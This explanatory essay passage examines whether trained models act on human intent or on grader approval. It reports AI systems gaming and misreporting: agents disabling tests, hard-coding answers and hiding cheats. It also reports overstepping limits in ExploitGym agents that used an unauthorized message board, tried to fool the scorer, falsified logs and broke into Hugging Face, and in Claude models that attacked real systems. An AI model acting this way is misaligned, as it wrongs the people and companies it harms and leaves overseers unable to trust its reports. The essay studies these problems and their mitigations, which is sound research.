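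The researchers built directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" from pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to code. The shortcut direction separated cheating attempts from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions such as formality scored 0.51 to 0.57. The directions barely changed during reinforcement learning (the cosine between the before and after versions was at least 0.99), so the concept was present before the model learned to use it. The other two directions tracked cheating less closely. In these models, the proxy therefore seems closer to the concept of a shortcut than to the concept of what the grader will approve.

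Wu and Tang then lowered the reward of attempts that scored high on the shortcut direction:

r′ = r − α × max(z, 0)

Here r is the original reward, z is how many standard deviations the attempt's shortcut score is above its group's average, and α sets the size of the penalty. Attempts below the average get no bonus, because a bonus could teach the model to hide the signal. The penalty suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the direction while the model wrote its answers. But a cheat that doesn't activate the direction still gets full reward, and the model might find one with longer training.

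### Instructions that permit the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour and test prompts that don't. It needs no access to a model's activations. Wichers and colleagues used it in *Inoculation Prompting*, the source of the experiment described earlier, in which users propose answers to arithmetic problems. Tan and colleagues introduced it in a separate paper from the same month, also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

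The simplest experiment by Tan and colleagues comes close to isolating how training prompts affect which habits a model learns. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish without them.

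Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This requires the model to already associate the instruction with the behaviour. To check this, they taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as naming the language did, though it hadn't before. Associating an assistant called Alice with capital letters had a weaker effect.

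For the coding assistant, such an instruction changes what the user has asked for. If the prompt asks only for code that passes the three visible tests, a function that gives every February 28 days is a good answer. The disputed labels, which had been the rater's mistakes, are then correct and no longer favour approval over intent. They don't favour intent either, because "what the rater approves" still fits every label.

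Wichers and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. Every training program was hard-coded to pass the one test in its prompt. Some models were trained with an instruction to write code that passes only that test and fails on any other input. They later wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than models trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions left the model better at writing correct programs than before fine-tuning, although the training data contained no correct programs. The researchers think the model learned from the hard-coded examples to follow instructions and write valid code. Its concept of a generally correct program must have come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining.

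An experiment with restaurant reviews gave a similar result. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always had high scores and the others always had low ones, and the test data reversed this. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

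In the largest test, reported in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat in the company's production reinforcement learning and had become misaligned in other ways too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. The instruction permits cheating, so the result concerns what else a model learns from being rewarded for it. Riché and colleagues note that during reinforcement learning the instruction can lead the model to try cheating more often.

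MacDiarmid and colleagues think the instruction breaks a link, learned in pretraining, between cheating and being a bad AI. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, invented documents did not break that link. This may be because a model instructed in the prompt to cheat is obeying when it does so, while the documents only presented cheating as harmless.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

A model can also lower its loss by learning to misbehave only when certain cues are present. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cues in models that seemed to have recovered. The table shows how often GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly.

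| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when told to answer inside a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0 | 0.41% with the same cue |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% when the question is for a class |

After inoculation, it can be hard to guess which cues will bring back the trained behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training prompts. Nine of the ten trained models seldom or never said that they were Hitler when tested without the instruction. With it, they nearly always did, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt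 unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer cues that triggered the persona.

The problem shrinks when the training resembles Anthropic's more closely. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training data, and 11.6% of the time if it had written the data itself. In the second case, neither a harmless instruction with similar wording nor one with the opposite meaning brought back misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much of the problem remains in production models.

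*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for these cues. Prompts whose activations are closer to those of the inoculated training prompts bring back more of the behaviour, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does. But the approach requires knowing which prompts to compare against. Re-elicitation also occurs in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word for a quarantined environment as the inoculation. Prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they included a statement that the model was not in quarantine.

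Riché and colleagues tried to avoid leaving any cue. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to show the unwanted trait, kept it attached and frozen while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded the first. In three settings where prompts had left cues, they found no new ones with this method. The method and two variants of it also partly succeeded in reducing sycophancy in the pretrained model where the other methods had failed. However, the basic version lost more of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did, and the averages over all nine settings are too uncertain to rank the methods firmly.

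With approval, the worry is that an assistant might serve users in ordinary chat but serve its grader whenever a task looks like training. Anthropic found that grader awareness was common in some coding environments and rare in real coding sessions, which fits this pattern but could also happen without any inoculation.

### Keeping raters out of the pretraining text

Developers could also try to prevent the model from forming the proxy concept. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant proposed that researchers consider building AI systems that model people as little as possible. One reason they gave was that people use their own judgement to check a system's output. If the system models that judgement well, its output may pass the check without being good, so passing is weaker evidence that the output is good.

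Suppressing the concept of human approval in an assistant is difficult because the intended concept, human intent, is also about people. A model that has learned little about what people approve of would also have learned little about what they want, and would misinterpret vague requests. Both concepts draw on the model's estimate of whether a user wants reassurance, so removing that estimate could make an assistant less flattering but also less able to tell when someone needs comfort.

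Filtering pretraining data can work for a well-defined subject. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks, though they could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Knowledge of what pleases people is not a well-defined subject, because it appears throughout reviews, school reports, letters and fiction. Fine-tuning would also restore some of it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programs became better at fooling people although no prompt described a rater.

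A narrower filter that removes only text about reward models, automated graders and the training of AI assistants might be worthwhile. Such text makes up a small part of the internet, and a model can understand its users without it. It can also give a model a detailed concept of a grader, as it did for the model trained on invented documents about reward-model biases. But a model could still apply its general idea of an exam to its own training, so the filter would probably make the concept of a grader less detailed without removing it.

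### Describing the intended concept in writing

Developers can also describe what they want instead of blocking the proxy. A constitution or model specification describes a model's intended behaviour in general, and a rubric lists what a grader should look for in one task. Words are well suited to describing the intended concept because ordinary text already distinguishes what a person wants from what that person will praise. For example, the documents that Li and colleagues added before fine-tuning determined which values a model learned from data that fitted several.

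In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) extracted a steering direction from moments when models referred to a written specification against reward hacking, and obtained two more directions by other methods. Steering with directions taken from coding tasks reduced cheating both in coding and in other domains, with little loss of capability. A written rule seems to activate something in the model that can change its behavior, at least when the model refers to the rule.

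A description has less effect when the training data contradict it. Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with ordinary fine-tuning followed by a good instruction at test time, such as a request for a general solution. On the hard-coded programs, inoculation did better than every instruction they tried. On the arithmetic task, the best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong only slightly reduced agreement with wrong answers. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse, so developers can't assume that a model will respond to a sentence as they intended.

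Even a clear document can teach the wrong concept. An answer that follows a constitution will usually please the people who wrote it, so most training examples fit both "do what this document asks" and "do what its authors will approve". If another model scores the answers against the document, they also fit "write what this grader will read as compliance". Learning this last concept would explain why a version of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos model kept declaring that it had followed instructions. Anthropic's constitution addresses part of the problem by explaining the reasons for its rules and discussing the risk of an AI that refuses to build a weapon only because a document forbids it, without caring about the harm.

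Researchers could adapt the paired documents of Højmark and colleagues to test whether a model acts on what people want or seeks their approval. One copy of the model would learn that the people who wrote its constitution want frank answers but give agreeable ones higher scores, and another copy would learn the reverse. The first copy should be franker if the model acts on what those people want, and the second if it seeks their approval.

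### Identifying the proxy first

Every method that suppresses a proxy depends on knowing what the proxy is. Concept ablation requires sparse autoencoders for each model and a person to interpret the features. Inoculation prompting requires a description that fits the proxy, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. Riché and colleagues found that an adapter with random weights was no better than doing nothing, and that an adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted one much less than the matching adapter did.

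Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by mixing extra examples into the training data. They chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. This amounts to searching for cases where the two concepts disagree, and it still requires a model that already acts on the proxy. Dubiński and colleagues also warn that mixing in good data can hide misbehaviour, so that it appears only when a cue is present.

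Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find the proxy without a description. They fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and look for the strongest single pattern in how its weights changed. At each place where fine-tuning alters the weights, the pattern consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. They then discard that model and fine-tune again from the start, removing the pattern from every update g:

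g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the update lies along the pattern. The pretrained model keeps whatever it already used those directions for, which concept ablation would delete. The method removed all the misalignment caused by insecure code while keeping 98% of what the model had learned about the task. It reduced the misalignment caused by bad medical advice about fivefold, and more than halved a drift to the political right in a model trained on financial advice from Reddit.

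The proof by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assumes that the unwanted pattern surprises the pretrained model much more than the task does, and therefore changes the weights more. That is plausible when the pattern is a malicious author behind every code sample. Approval is much less surprising, because reviewers mostly approve code that works, and the labels that favor approval over intent may be 2% of the total. The strongest pattern in the weights would then probably be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the pattern and judge whether it is worth removing. To judge that for approval, a developer would need answers that raters approve but users don't want, labeled by someone who can tell the difference.

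## Evidence from released models

For several days in April 2025, ChatGPT gave the public answers that people approved of but that didn't serve them. Such answers are hard to collect for an experiment.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

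According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores ChatGPT's answers during training with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

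The checks before launch had much the same weakness. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The users weren't an independent check, since training had already rewarded the model for pleasing people like them. Wentworth had expected roughly this failure from developers who keep whichever models seem to do what people want.

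An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help with advice that users come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and some people stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a model less useful to the people approving. It doesn't show that GPT-4o represented the difference between intent and approval. The model may have predicted what each user wanted to hear, or it may have learned a general habit of warmth and agreement without modeling individual users. It may also have tried to give people what they wanted but overestimated how much reassurance they wanted, as Cheng and colleagues suspect of other models.

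One hint suggests that the model could still tell the difference. On the Sunday night before the rollback, OpenAI tried to reduce much of the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This could only work if the model already had some idea of what a less flattering answer looks like, but OpenAI gave no figures on how well it worked.

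The explanation of the cause is also tentative, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and had released several changes together. Only OpenAI could train the same model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in 2025 that some models, especially o3, cheated unusually often on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small, one-week replication by a software engineer. o3 cheated in all ten runs. When the engineer added an instruction about the situation to the prompt, o3 cheated in three of ten runs, and the other seven looked like genuine attempts.

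Ten runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. So o3 could make an honest attempt but didn't by default. We can't tell whether the instruction made it give more weight to what the user wanted or made it expect a penalty for cheating. The toy experiment with odd and even numbers is clearer on this point, because an o3 checkpoint sometimes took the reward even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

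In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. By that definition, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

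| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The lowest is probably too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated, and the highest is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. Still, a grader who accepted every passing result would credit Sol with a horizon more than 20 times as long as a grader who caught the cheating would. In the example of the coding assistant and its rater, this would mean a very large number of programs that pass but don't work.

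A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats, not whether it recognized that a strategy was off limits. Concealment is better evidence of that recognition, because a model has little reason to hide something it thinks the user wants. METR noted that Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

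METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious misalignment. METR might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of observed cheating could therefore mean that a model acts on human intent more often or that it hides its cheating better. The rates also depend on the wording of the prompts. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but did not change its conclusions because of the review.

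### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings.

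About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a general way to work out the flags without exploiting anything. An agent that wanted only the flag could have stopped there. But these agents worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. They spent days trying to make the cheats look legitimate, including by trying to manipulate the scorer and falsify the records of their own actions. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive they gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

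This is probably the clearest case so far of models representing the intended concept but acting on another. The agents planned how to disguise their cheats as real solutions, which required some idea of what a real solution is.

However, the agents may have represented something narrower than what OpenAI's researchers wanted. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and a reader of the investigation pointed out that the benchmark's public scoring code penalizes flags found by an unintended route. "Legitimate" may therefore have meant only "what the scorer will accept". The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. One of the worst examples the investigators found was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

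The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which makes the incident an accidental version of the contrastive belief experiments. If they had believed that the scorer checked only the flag, they would have had no reason to work on disguises. The agent that organized much of this research thought of itself as poisoned and was especially interested in tampering with logs. It also had a larger budget than the agent whose work it took over, so the comparison between the two is confounded.

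Not every agent behaved the same way. One recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another had found the credentials and designed a malicious upload for the attack, but then vetoed a plan to manipulate people. The models' training still allowed different choices in the same situation.

The conditions strongly favoured this behaviour. ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking, and readers of the full report quote its estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. This fits the earlier prediction that pressure towards a proxy is greatest where a model can't do the task. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would cheat on a task they could solve.

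Most of the activity examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* came from unreleased models, mainly an internal one that the investigators call "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Readers commenting on the report noted that the investigators' fixed set of questions didn't include how the behaviour arose, that nearly all their data came from a single week, and that they couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

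The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts. In one case, the analysing model failed to say that the misleading code change was deceptive, though the investigators had no specific evidence that it had deliberately played this down. Any motive that such a summary attributes to the agents is one model's interpretation of reasoning that another model wrote.

### What Claude said it believed

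A model's stated reasoning can be unreliable evidence of its beliefs, as Anthropic learned from four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Based on Claude's reasoning, Anthropic first reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from its reasoning alone.

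The researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

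Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it makes it harder to tell which concept a model acted on by reading its explanation. The model's belief that everything was simulated happened to permit whatever the task needed. An automated monitor that reads models' reasoning also accepted this belief, so it would have missed the incident. Measurements of the model's activations weakly suggested that its statements were more confident than its internal state, but didn't establish what it believed.

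Editing the evidence was more informative for Claude Opus 4.7. The model realized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour therefore depended on what it thought people had permitted. This would be expected of a model acting on human intent, but a model that anticipated a penalty for unauthorized attacks would do the same.

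These incidents came to light through a difficult search. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that had internet access and contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, which suggests that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. But all four came from evaluations built by the same partner, and a model can only attack a real system if a mistake gives it the opportunity. The number of incidents therefore depends at least as much on those mistakes as on what the models would do if they had the chance.

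Anthropic also searched its training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. If a developer with full access can't trace an incident to its source, outsiders who see only the transcripts have little hope of showing that a particular reward selected a particular concept. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the results. The investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

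### Habits or pursuit

The Hugging Face incident prompted a dispute about what ordinary users of these models should conclude. Starting from METR's results, one critic who uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day argues that it would be nearly useless if it looked for a way to cheat on every task, because most requests have no hidden answer to find. The critic finds Sol very useful and has never noticed it cheating, in conversations about software design or in writing code.

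The critic distinguishes two things that reward can teach. A habit, or "reflex", stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. In flexible pursuit, the model changes its methods when the evidence changes, as the ExploitGym agents did when an approach failed. On this view, the faults people meet in ordinary use are almost all habits, and pursuit appears mainly when the context looks like a graded exercise, with a clear task and a score at the end.

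The main evidence is Claude Fable 5's tendency to advertise its own honesty. When a user says this is annoying, Fable can explain accurately why the habit doesn't work on that user, but it has great difficulty stopping, whereas a model trying to please the user would stop. The critic also reports that Claude models exploited every gap in a score they were given to maximize, but used sensible judgement when they were instead given the scoring rubric as a description of what was wanted. The critic acknowledges that these are one person's impressions.

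Schoen and colleagues reply that the critic gives too much weight to personal experience. They think that models reward hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, and they cite the contrastive belief results as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. They also question the critic's claim that Sol's skill at software design carried over from training on tasks with checkable answers. The critic thinks developers can't train this skill directly, but developers probably do grade design, using other models and written rubrics, so Sol may have learned it directly.

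The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. The critic accepts the contrastive belief results and agrees that some users see frequent cheating. They still disagree about how much of ordinary use brings out the pursuit of reward, and whether habits and pursuit are different in kind. Another reader doubted that they are, since more varied training could make a habit more and more sensitive to circumstances until it was hard to distinguish from a strategy.

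The evidence about Fable's habit is weaker than it looks. When a user objects, the model learns what the user wants, but not what its grader will approve. If the grader checks whether an answer declares its honesty, a model that flexibly pursued the grader's approval would keep making the declaration however much the user complained. The critic partly concedes this, suggesting that the judge in training probably checked for the behaviour itself and not for its effect on users. So the persistence of the habit is evidence against the proxy "what the user wants to hear" but not against "what the grader will approve".

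Good behaviour in ordinary use is ambiguous too. One reader suggested that with complicated rubrics and realistic prompts, a model can't easily predict what its grader will reward, so the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants. Such a model would look well-intentioned while seeking reward.

Supervision also confounds the contrast between graded and ordinary tasks. Another reader gets good results when checking in often. After leaving a model to work alone until a few hundred tests passed, the same reader found that it had disabled 15 of them and written special cases for 10 others. The cheating could have been caused by the score, the long unsupervised run, or parts of the task that may have been too hard.

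Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by adapting the paired documents of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of Fable would learn that graders penalize declarations of honesty, and another that graders reward them. If the declarations are a habit, both copies should keep making them, but if the model is pursuing approval, the first copy should make fewer. The researchers would also need to run both copies on the same tasks with and without a visible score, and with frequent or no check-ins from a user. The critic would expect the copies to differ mainly when a score is visible. If they also differed in ordinary conversation, the model would be acting on its beliefs about graders even when no grader was present.
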